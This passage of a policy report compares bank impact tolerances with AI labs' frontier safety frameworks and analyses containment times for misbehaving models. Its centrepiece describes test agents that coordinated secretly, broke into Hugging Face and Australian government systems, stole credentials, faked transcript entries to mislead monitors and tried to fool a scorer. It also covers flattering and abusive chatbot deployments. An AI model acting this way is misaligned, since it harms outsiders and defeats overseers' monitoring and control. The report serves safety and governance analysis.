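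None of these figures isolates the effect of the rules. Banks started preparing years before March 2025, so there was no sudden change to measure, and their technology and their customers' habits were changing at the same time. A simple comparison over time could also mislead, because incidents can fall without the UK rules, as they did in Norway. *Appendix 2* (2026), from Norway's financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, records 206 technology incidents in 2019, 408 in 2023 and 313 in 2025. If British incidents had fallen by nearly a quarter between 2023 and 2025, as Norway's did, people would probably have credited the UK rules.

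A fair test would compare the length of each outage with the tolerance the bank had set, but the published figures do not allow this. Supervisors may soon be better able to make the comparison. Under a supervisory statement from the PRA (2026), new rules will require firms to report operational incidents in initial, intermediate and final phases from 18 March 2027.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The same fault hit many financial firms on the same day, so their responses are easier to compare than responses to ordinary outages. By then the rules had been in force for more than two years, but firms still had eight months to make sure they could stay within their tolerances.

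The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports that the effect on firms varied, that no sector suffered more than the others, and that there was "minimal consumer harm". Firms that had mapped their important business services could decide which to restore first. Those that had mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, quickly understood how exposed they were. Firms also benefited from having rehearsed a failure of several services at once.

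This is the most direct evidence that the method helps, but it is weak. The FCA does not say how many firms were affected or how long they took to recover, and it does not compare similar firms with and without good maps. Well-run firms probably make better maps and would recover faster anyway. The FCA was also judging the results of its own rules. It published its lessons on 31 October, and Reuters' *UK finance firms told to beef up buffers against CrowdStrike-like events* (2024) reported them as a call for firms to prepare better.

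The weaknesses the FCA found are more convincing, because it had less reason to exaggerate them. Some of the affected firms supplied services to other regulated firms, which spread the disruption. Firms also varied widely in how quickly and fully they notified the regulator. The FCA suggested that firms consider releasing updates to one group of users at a time, to contain a failure before it reaches everyone. AI labs could do the same with new models.

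### What the regulator found in firms' own assessments

Firms must write a self-assessment of how well they meet the rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed these self-assessments and published its conclusions in March 2026. It found that firms had done significant work by the deadline, including investing in standby data centres and in backups that nobody can alter. Many were also testing their suppliers more rigorously. The FCA said that preparing for the rules had made many firms rethink their risks. This is reasonable evidence that the rules changed what firms do, but much weaker evidence that customers now suffer less.

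The assessments also had gaps. Pinsent Masons' *FCA's operational resilience findings necessitate action on contracts* (2026) reports that many firms' maps focused on technology, although the rules also cover people, processes, facilities and information, and that weaknesses remained in how firms handled suppliers. Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026) advises firms to explain their methods and judgements clearly instead of relying on broad assertions, which suggests that some had not done so.

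The FCA also recognised that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. Since March 2025, the rules have required firms to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA put recent examples of both kinds of disruption, including outages at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, in that category. This suggests that many firms may not yet fully meet the central requirement.

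In October 2026 a major failure at Google Cloud disrupted several UK banks. Cavaglieri's *5 reasons you need a backup bank account* reports that the FCA's chief executive has since urged households to open a backup account. The advice is sensible, but it leaves customers to arrange the kind of substitute that the PRA tells banks not to count on.

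## How do AI labs plan for a model that escapes control?

UK banks have to decide in advance how long each important service may be disrupted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish detailed frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, but none of these frameworks sets a limit on how long a misbehaving model may keep acting. They are mostly about whether a model is safe enough to release.

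When a security alert at OpenAI flagged the Hugging Face break-in on 19 July 2026, these versions were current:

- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European law. The older OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.
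- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect from 8 July.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April.

### Thresholds before release

METR introduced the frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm unless the lab adds safeguards.

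Google DeepMind first works out how a model could cause severe harm, then defines the minimum abilities it would need to do so as a Critical Capability Level. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, staff test how close it is to each level. They also set an alert threshold, meant to warn them before a model reaches the level. If a model crosses the threshold, they analyze it more closely and prepare a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the model has reached the level, they also write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which the company must accept before release.

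Google DeepMind has a lower threshold that directly concerns loss of control. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". From then on, the company periodically reassesses the risk, including from its own staff's use of the model, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

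OpenAI sorts models into three loss-of-control tiers, which it describes as largely exploratory. A Tier 1 model can finish well-defined coding tasks and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model does long, complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control. The tiers describe what a model can do, so staff could not use them during an incident to judge how fast they had to act.

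A firm sets an impact tolerance by assuming that a failure has already happened, however unlikely it was. A lab using a capability threshold tries to find out whether a failure is possible, then adds safeguards until it considers the risk acceptable. OpenAI weighs both the scale and the probability of harm in judging that risk.

The labs have good reasons to concentrate on prevention. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, switching the model off the next day does little good, and a lab cannot recall stolen weights.

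But prevention depends on the tests being right. Google DeepMind treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk because such a model "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute much to severe harm. OpenAI concedes that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. METR (2025) found no consensus among labs on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. If the tests miss something, the lab has already cleared the model and has written down much less about what to do next than about prevention. TSB was in a similar position in 2018, when its plans covered only the smaller failures it expected.

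### What the frameworks say about incidents

| | OpenAI (28 May 2026) | Anthropic (8 July 2026) | Google DeepMind (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a released model? | Not stated | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment; no separate emergency authority | Not stated; an unnamed "governance function" approves releases |
| What triggers escalation? | Staff's assessment of an incident's severity, under a separate plan | No incident trigger; decisions follow periodic risk reports | Mainly a model's closeness to a capability threshold; incidents may prompt a review |
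| Is there a time limit for containment? | No | No | No |
| Are drills required? | No | No, although the May 2025 version promised them | No |

OpenAI says the most about incidents, and its framework summarises a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They use the plan to decide whether it is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate, contain the incident if necessary and deal with the cause.

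This follows the standard steps of incident response fairly closely. The details missing from the summary are mostly those an outsider would need to judge the plan, including the severity levels, how quickly staff must act at each level, and who can order them to switch a model off. A review afterwards is optional, though the PRA's definition of resilience includes learning from disruptions.

OpenAI mentions deadlines only for reporting incidents to the authorities. The EU's code of practice gives a lab two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A lab could meet that deadline while the model was still running.

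Anthropic is the clearest about who decides. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The board and a separate oversight trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic publishes these assessments every three to six months, with extra ones for some new models. That timetable is reasonable for planning but no use in an emergency, and the policy contains no emergency procedures.

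### Anthropic's earlier promise to withdraw models

Anthropic promised more in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, than it does now. It committed to writing procedures for several kinds of incident, including a security breach involving model weights and a severe jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The procedures were to cover restricting access to a model in an emergency, and Anthropic promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready.

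The same version explained how Anthropic would withdraw a model. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for certain subjects. If those measures were not enough, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic expected to need this only rarely. The trigger was a dangerous capability, so the promise didn't clearly apply to a model with modest abilities that had started to misbehave.

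Version 2.2 also included something close to an impact tolerance. It required Anthropic to show, for its more capable models, that it would find and fix any breach of a released model's safeguards "promptly enough" to keep the breach from meaningfully helping an attacker cause a catastrophe. This tied the speed of the response to the harm a delay would cause, as a bank's impact tolerance does. But the requirement covered people misusing a model, not a model acting on its own, and Anthropic never set a numerical time limit for "promptly".

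None of these commitments appears in version 3.4. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also now considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

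Those arguments don't explain why Anthropic would drop a promise to rehearse, because a company can practise switching off its own model regardless of what its competitors do. The exercises may well have continued, since Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's AI law, covers how it responds to safety incidents.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold.

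### Who can give the order

Google DeepMind may update its safeguards and safety case for a released model after an incident. Any important change to the safety case goes to "the appropriate governance function", but the company's framework does not identify this body. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework's one-paragraph governance section as thin. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of Google DeepMind's executives. It also urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that advises on whether risks are acceptable.

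Senior executives may be the right people to decide on a release because it can wait, but stopping an incident is urgent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took up to about 180 actions an hour on average. If engineers had noticed the break-in but needed an executive's permission to stop it, the agents could have taken about that many more actions during each hour of waiting. A lab could avoid the delay by letting the engineer on duty switch a model off and leaving executives to decide when to switch it back on, but none of the three frameworks does this.

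The frameworks also leave a gap, because their most detailed checks come at release, and a model that escapes during testing has not yet gone through them. OpenAI applies its risk assessment to models it has released and, in some cases, to those its staff use. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards for outside releases and high-risk internal use, but not for further development. The models in the July incident were still being tested. Models at that stage have some protection, since OpenAI's incident response plan has a broader scope and both companies have general security measures.

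### What companies say they can do

The published frameworks probably understate what labs can do in an emergency. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its 2025 index, OpenAI replied that it could quickly roll back a model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use. It had already rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI also said that its plans included designated response leads, on-call staff and escalation thresholds, but it did not say what the thresholds were.

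Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, gave a more specific answer. It said it had tested its ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and had held at least one full live emergency drill in the past year. It also reported having a written plan with a threshold for triggering an emergency response, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster.

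On paper this goes further than anything in the three larger labs' frameworks, which is surprising because Z.ai had not published a safety framework by mid-2026. But the answer is worded like a list of options on a questionnaire, so the 12 hours may be the institute's figure rather than Z.ai's own target. Z.ai also cannot roll back the copies of its open models that other people run.

Even taken at face value, the 12-hour target is closer to a recovery time objective than to an impact tolerance. It covers one technical step, and it presumably starts when somebody decides to take that step. Containment time starts earlier, at the model's first harmful unauthorised action. If a lab took four days to notice the problem and 12 hours to roll the model back, containment would take 108 hours, and the lab would still have met its target.

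### RAND's proposals

Somani and colleagues examined the whole response in a July 2025 RAND study and found problems at each stage. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently when tested. Thresholds for declaring an emergency are missing, and the published safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls are essential for containment but may not be enough.

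They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols, hold regular training exercises and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". They also suggest that governments agree with developers on criteria for detecting loss of control and keep track of large computing resources. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't include a specific time limit for "rapid" containment.

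The finding about thresholds is still mostly true. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Z.ai both said they had thresholds for escalating an incident, but outside emergency services and other labs had not seen them and so could not use them.

Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anybody detects it. The administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained in July is the kind of resource that could make a later shutdown much harder. The risk of late detection is a good reason to measure containment time from the model's first harmful action. A lab that measured from detection could report short containment times even if its models had acted undetected for hours or days.

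### Apollo's playbook

Stix and colleagues, whose three degrees of loss of control separate a minor Deviation from Bounded and Strict loss of control, spend much of their November 2025 playbook on preparation. They argue that nobody understands models' abilities and tendencies well enough to base planning on them alone. They concentrate on what people can control from outside, and divide it into three parts:

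- The deployment context is where an organisation uses a system and for what, such as running part of a power grid.
- Affordances are the means the system has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection.
- Permissions are what people have authorised the system to do with those means.

For each affordance, the organisation should consider whether the task needs it, list everything the system could do with it, and then restrict the permissions as far as the task allows. Before OpenAI's July tests began, for example, somebody following the playbook would have had to list escape as a possible use of the service that supplied software packages, and they might not have thought of it.

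This resembles how a bank maps the resources behind a service, except that the lab is identifying what it may have to cut off rather than what it must keep running. A good list of affordances would save time in an incident because staff would already know which connections to close.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that preparation is needed because society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" as companies give more capable systems more access. In that state, a single malfunction could cause Bounded or Strict loss of control. Each change to a system or its access creates another chance of such a malfunction, and avoiding loss of control forever would require that none ever occur, which no complex technology has managed.

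The argument depends on how the risk of each roll changes over time. If, for illustration, every roll had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 100 rolls safely would be about 37% (0.99^100), and the chance of getting through 300 would be about 5%. If safeguards improved fast enough to keep shrinking the risk of each roll, the total risk could stay low indefinitely. Apollo considers this highly implausible and says that nobody could verify it in advance. The weaker conclusion, that a lab should not plan on perfect prevention, holds in both cases.

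Apollo Research therefore wants society to delay reaching the state of vulnerability and, once there, to hold off disaster with layers of protection, including thorough testing, close monitoring, limits on what systems can affect, and emergency response plans that are "comprehensive" and "easy-to-enact". It also accepts that organisations may have to give up some deployments. The summary gives no target for how quickly an emergency plan should work or how much harm it should allow.

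### Has anybody set a maximum tolerable impact?

An impact tolerance for a misbehaving model would have to set limits on how much harm is acceptable and for how long. Several of these documents contain figures that slightly resemble such a tolerance.

| Source | Figure | Purpose of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Helps to define the severe risks that the framework covers |
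| Stix and colleagues | About $1.4 billion of economic damage | Separates a Deviation from Bounded loss of control |
| Z.ai, in its answer to the Future of Life Institute | 12 hours | Time to roll a model back worldwide |
| Somani and colleagues | None | They call for "rapid" containment |

None of them is a maximum tolerable impact. The two dollar figures sort harms into categories, and neither has a time period attached. Treating them as limits that a lab may approach would also be a mistake, because $900 million of damage from a model would fall below both, and hardly anyone would call that tolerable.

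Research from later in 2026 has made more progress on prediction than on limits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on three factors using 29 tests. The factors were misaligned motive (pursuing aims that people did not intend), the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three factor scores to get an overall score:

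loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

They then tested the models in 400 simulated cases, and counted a failure only when a model both achieved the harmful objective and went undetected by a monitoring model. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 between a model's score and its average failure rate. For individual models on individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57.

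The result is promising, but 13 models is a small sample. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario by combining one element from each of the same three factors, so some correlation was to be expected. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an old and fairly weak model, and a better one might have caught more failures.

A lab could use such a score to decide which models to watch most closely or which need the fastest shutdown, but it would still have to choose the time limit itself. The score could mislead a lab about containment, because multiplying the factors gives a low result to any model that is bad at hiding, even if it could do a great deal of damage before someone switches it off.

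## How quickly have labs stopped misbehaving models?

The leading labs' frameworks set no time limit for containing a model, but three incidents give an idea of how long it takes in practice. OpenAI's test agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and the alert that led the company to stop them came eight days later. In April 2025 OpenAI took about five days to withdraw an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took about 16 hours to stop its chatbot Grok from posting abuse. Nearly all of these times come from the companies themselves.

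### Warnings before the break-in

The trouble at OpenAI started well before July. On 26 May, agents gained internet access that the company had not intended them to have. The same day, agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to create a dataset on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the later break-in. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised internet access at around that time. It also saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving each other notes.

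On 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government statistics website, as Hashim reported in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (2026). Nine days later, a security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

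When the agents overloaded that service on 4 July, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC that night.

OpenAI partly blames poor communication for the failure. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board and did not see why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. That is a reasonable explanation for 5 July, but a poor one for 27 June, when the responders knew about the message board and let the test continue. They were watching a hacking test, where some hacking is normal, and probably had no rule for deciding when the hacking had gone too far. OpenAI has since started writing down which behaviours must trigger a response.

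The company also says the agents' behaviour did not clearly fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. In early July, staff treated the behaviour as a security fault and reported the flaw to the software's developer.

Commercial pressure may have contributed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The emails were about monitoring in general, so they are not evidence that anyone overruled a request to stop a particular test.

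Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this and says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### The break-in and the response

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

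The agents extracted the first credentials from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July and ran their first commands there that afternoon. According to OpenAI, they took under 13 hours to go from controlling one worker process to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. A lab that noticed a day late could not have prevented the takeover, but it could still have prevented some of the theft, since the agents did not copy Hugging Face's source code until 13 July.

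OpenAI did not stop this attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at around the start of 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, about two days after the agents got in. At that point, OpenAI did not yet suspect that its agents were involved. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

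Meanwhile, the agents were moving through OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July a security alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials. They also took full control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account. At 17:34, an agent solved one of its assigned hacking tasks.

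OpenAI dates its initial containment to 20 July, when it blocked the test completely and cut the research environment's network access. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still receiving a little traffic. This suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its models were running. UK banks have to map the resources behind each important service, which should make this kind of oversight less likely.

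How long the whole response took depends on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | To detection on 19 July | To initial containment on 20 July | To the last known shutdown on 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unintended internet access, 26 May | 54 days | 55 days | 64 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days | 9 days | 18 days |

Containment time starts at the first harmful action. Dating that action to 11 July is fair for the harm to Hugging Face but generous to OpenAI, because the Australian break-in had happened 31 days before the alert. The May date is harder to defend, because it is unclear whether the agents had harmed anyone by then, although they were certainly doing things nobody had authorised, including using other people's login tokens.

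### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection to the break-in, and told the public on 21 July. This was quick, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long.

Australia had to wait much longer. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). He made the breaches public on 23 September, 97 days after the break-in of 18 June. The agents had not reached individuals' medical records. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Within days it disclosed a hack of another Australian agency, according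 to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

The difference between one day and almost three months suggests that OpenAI had no fixed procedure for telling outsiders what its agents had done to them. A late warning can be as damaging to the people affected as a late shutdown, because they cannot change their passwords or check their systems until they know something has happened.

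### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but their report does not assess how well the company responded. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the team that noticed something in late May and the alert on 19 July.

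The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that this model made mistakes and may have described the agents' behaviour too charitably. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI, which built the model, chose its investigators and decided what they saw. METR's researchers found OpenAI forthcoming and received much more data when they asked. Even so, almost everything known about the speed of the response comes from OpenAI.

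The investigators also found that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, which could affect any future timeline. At least 96 of the transcripts contained such fakes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes METR found, unless the monitors use different records from the ones METR received. Those fakes were small experiments, so they probably do not change the dates given here. But to measure containment time, a lab will need logs that its agents cannot edit.

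### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Before the incident, they covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests involved in the breach. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

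The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it tuned the monitors on this incident. Reading the agents' reasoning seems to be a good way to catch them, since METR found that they worked hard to disguise their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. Future models may disguise both.

An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, so OpenAI has changed how it responds to alerts. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

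This rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, they could have continued only by showing that the alert was false, and it was not. A pause that day would have come two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 19 July, a pause within half an hour of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

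Both improvements depend on conditions that OpenAI had not fully met when it announced the rule in August. First, someone has to class the alert as severe. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels, and staff might not have classed network scanning during a hacking test as severe. Second, staff need a way to stop the right agents quickly, and OpenAI was still building tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

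The 30 minutes cover only the decision, not the time a monitor takes to notice the behaviour or the time it takes to shut everything down. OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. Even if everyone met their targets, an alert could take up to an hour to lead to a pause, though that would still be much faster than in July.

Several other changes address the causes of misbehavior rather than the speed of the response. OpenAI has put riskier tests behind two independent layers of network isolation, and it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also promised to specify who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart when a model misbehaves, which its published framework had left unclear.

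### Two failures in front of customers

The July incident is a limited guide to what would happen with a deployed model. OpenAI was testing the agents with some of its usual safeguards off, and it could stop them without interrupting service to customers. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Two failures from 2025 show how companies have dealt with models that the public was using.

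OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version praised users too much and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests and a trial with users had gone well. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so publicly. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid new faults. That caution was reasonable, given that RBS had caused weeks of disruption in 2012 by undoing an upgrade. The GPT-4o times come from OpenAI's own account, published on 2 May 2025.

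At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed software that supplied instructions to Grok's account on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the account's replies that afternoon. In an apology on 12 July, it said the change had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions that made Grok echo extremist posts by users. According to xAI, the underlying model was not the cause, so the company could fix the fault without replacing the model.

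### Where the time went

| | OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | 11 July, at Hugging Face | 24 April, as the release began | Night of 7 to 8 July |
| First warning | Late May, from an internal team | Before release, from expert testers | 8 July, from users |
| Detection | 19 July | By 27 April | Morning of 8 July |
| Containment | 20 July (initial measures) | Partial on 27 April; rollback finished about 29 April | Afternoon of 8 July |
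| Public disclosure | 21 July | 27 April | 8 July; explanation on 12 July |
| Harm to detection | 8 days | About 3 days | Under 13 hours |
| Detection to containment | About 1 day | About 2 days for the full rollback | At least 3 hours |
| Total | 9 days | About 5 days | About 16 hours |

In the July 2026 incident, nearly all the delay came before detection. Responders began stopping runs about 205 hours after the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials, and the alert came about 199 hours after that theft. Halving the time OpenAI's staff took to respond to the alert would have saved less than three hours.

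However, the detection on 19 July was at least the fourth sign of trouble, after the team's observations in late May, the alert on 27 June and the outage in early July. People at OpenAI had known for weeks that agents were misbehaving, and the company lost most of that time because nobody decided that the behaviour was serious enough to stop the tests. The GPT-4o release went wrong in a similar way on a smaller scale, because OpenAI heard its testers' doubts but gave more weight to its other results. In both cases, better monitoring would not have been enough without a rule about what staff must do when they get a warning.

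The faults in the two deployed models, GPT-4o and Grok, were caught sooner because the public could see them. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery and circulated Grok's posts within hours or days, whereas no outsider could see what OpenAI's test agents were doing until Hugging Face found them in its systems. GPT-4o took longer to stop than the test agents did. OpenAI began halting its test runs within six hours of the July alert, but it needed about two days to return ChatGPT's users to an older model safely.

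Both delays could occur with a deployed agent. If it quietly misused a customer's systems, users might see nothing to complain about, and the lab would still have to withdraw a product that many businesses relied on.

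## Can a lab set an impact tolerance for a misbehaving model?

A lab could set an impact tolerance for a misbehaving model, but copying the banking version directly would be nearly useless, because that version limits how long customers may go without a service. The lab needs to limit how long a model may go on doing harm. To set that limit, it has to decide how much harm to outsiders is too much, then work out how quickly the model could cause that much.

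Nobody appears to have proposed that labs set impact tolerances for their own models. The nearest published idea is Shelby's proposal in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) that financial firms extend their impact tolerances to the AI systems they use. EY's *When AI breaks containment, can we still control the response?*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, suggests that boards ask how quickly their organisation can detect and contain a misbehaving system, but gives no maximum time. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reports a finding by Guidelight AI Standards that few of the top labs have published a plan for shutting down a model that resists control. The containment limit here is therefore original analysis. It uses the PRA's method, but neither the PRA nor any lab has endorsed it.

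### What the tolerance would protect

A lab could try to protect its customers' access to the model, its own ability to monitor and stop the model, or outsiders the model might harm.

A model can misbehave without breaching an impact tolerance for customers' access, which is what a bank would protect. OpenAI reported that the July 2026 incident had no effect on the availability of its products, so the company would have stayed within a limit of four hours' downtime. During the incident, its agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

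An availability limit can also reward the wrong response. In early July OpenAI rebuilt a damaged internal service and restarted its tests within three days. That was a decent performance by the standard of a recovery time objective, but it also let the agents get back on the internet.

Shelby's version is better than a plain downtime limit because it also covers correctness. In one of the paper's examples, a model that scores loan applications keeps answering on time while its scores become less accurate for a new group of customers. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed. This would help with a deployed model that does bad work for its users, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that harmed it were not providing it with a service.

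Protecting the lab's own control is more promising. A lab could, for example, require that no agent run for more than ten minutes without a working monitor and off switch. OpenAI would have broken that rule before the break-in began, because its monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover the tests. Staff can also check whether such a rule is being followed without knowing whether anyone has been harmed. However, a lab can have control and fail to use it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

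Control is therefore like the approval step behind a bank's trading service, which has to work but does not get its own tolerance. The outcome that matters for a lab is that outsiders do not suffer intolerable harm. The FCA's test for banks is similar, but it concerns a firm's clients, whereas a lab's test would also have to cover people who have never heard of the lab.

### From a harm limit to a time limit

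The tolerance would be a maximum containment time, running from the model's first harmful unauthorised action until it can no longer act. Every stage of the response has to fit inside it:

detection + verification + decision + shutdown ≤ maximum containment time

How long the maximum should be depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose an agent takes over one online account and uses it to reach others, so that the number of affected accounts doubles at a steady pace. The lab decides that 64 accounts is the most it could tolerate. Then:

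maximum containment time = doubling time × log2(limit ÷ accounts affected at the start)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Going from 1 account to 64 takes six doublings, so if the number of accounts doubles every 2 hours, the lab has 12 hours. If it doubles every 30 minutes, the lab has 3 hours. These figures are illustrative.

| Doubling time | Maximum for 64 accounts | Maximum for 128 accounts | Accounts affected if the lab misses the 64-account deadline by an hour |
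|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 hours | 14 hours | About 91 |
| 30 minutes | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 256 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | About 262,000 |

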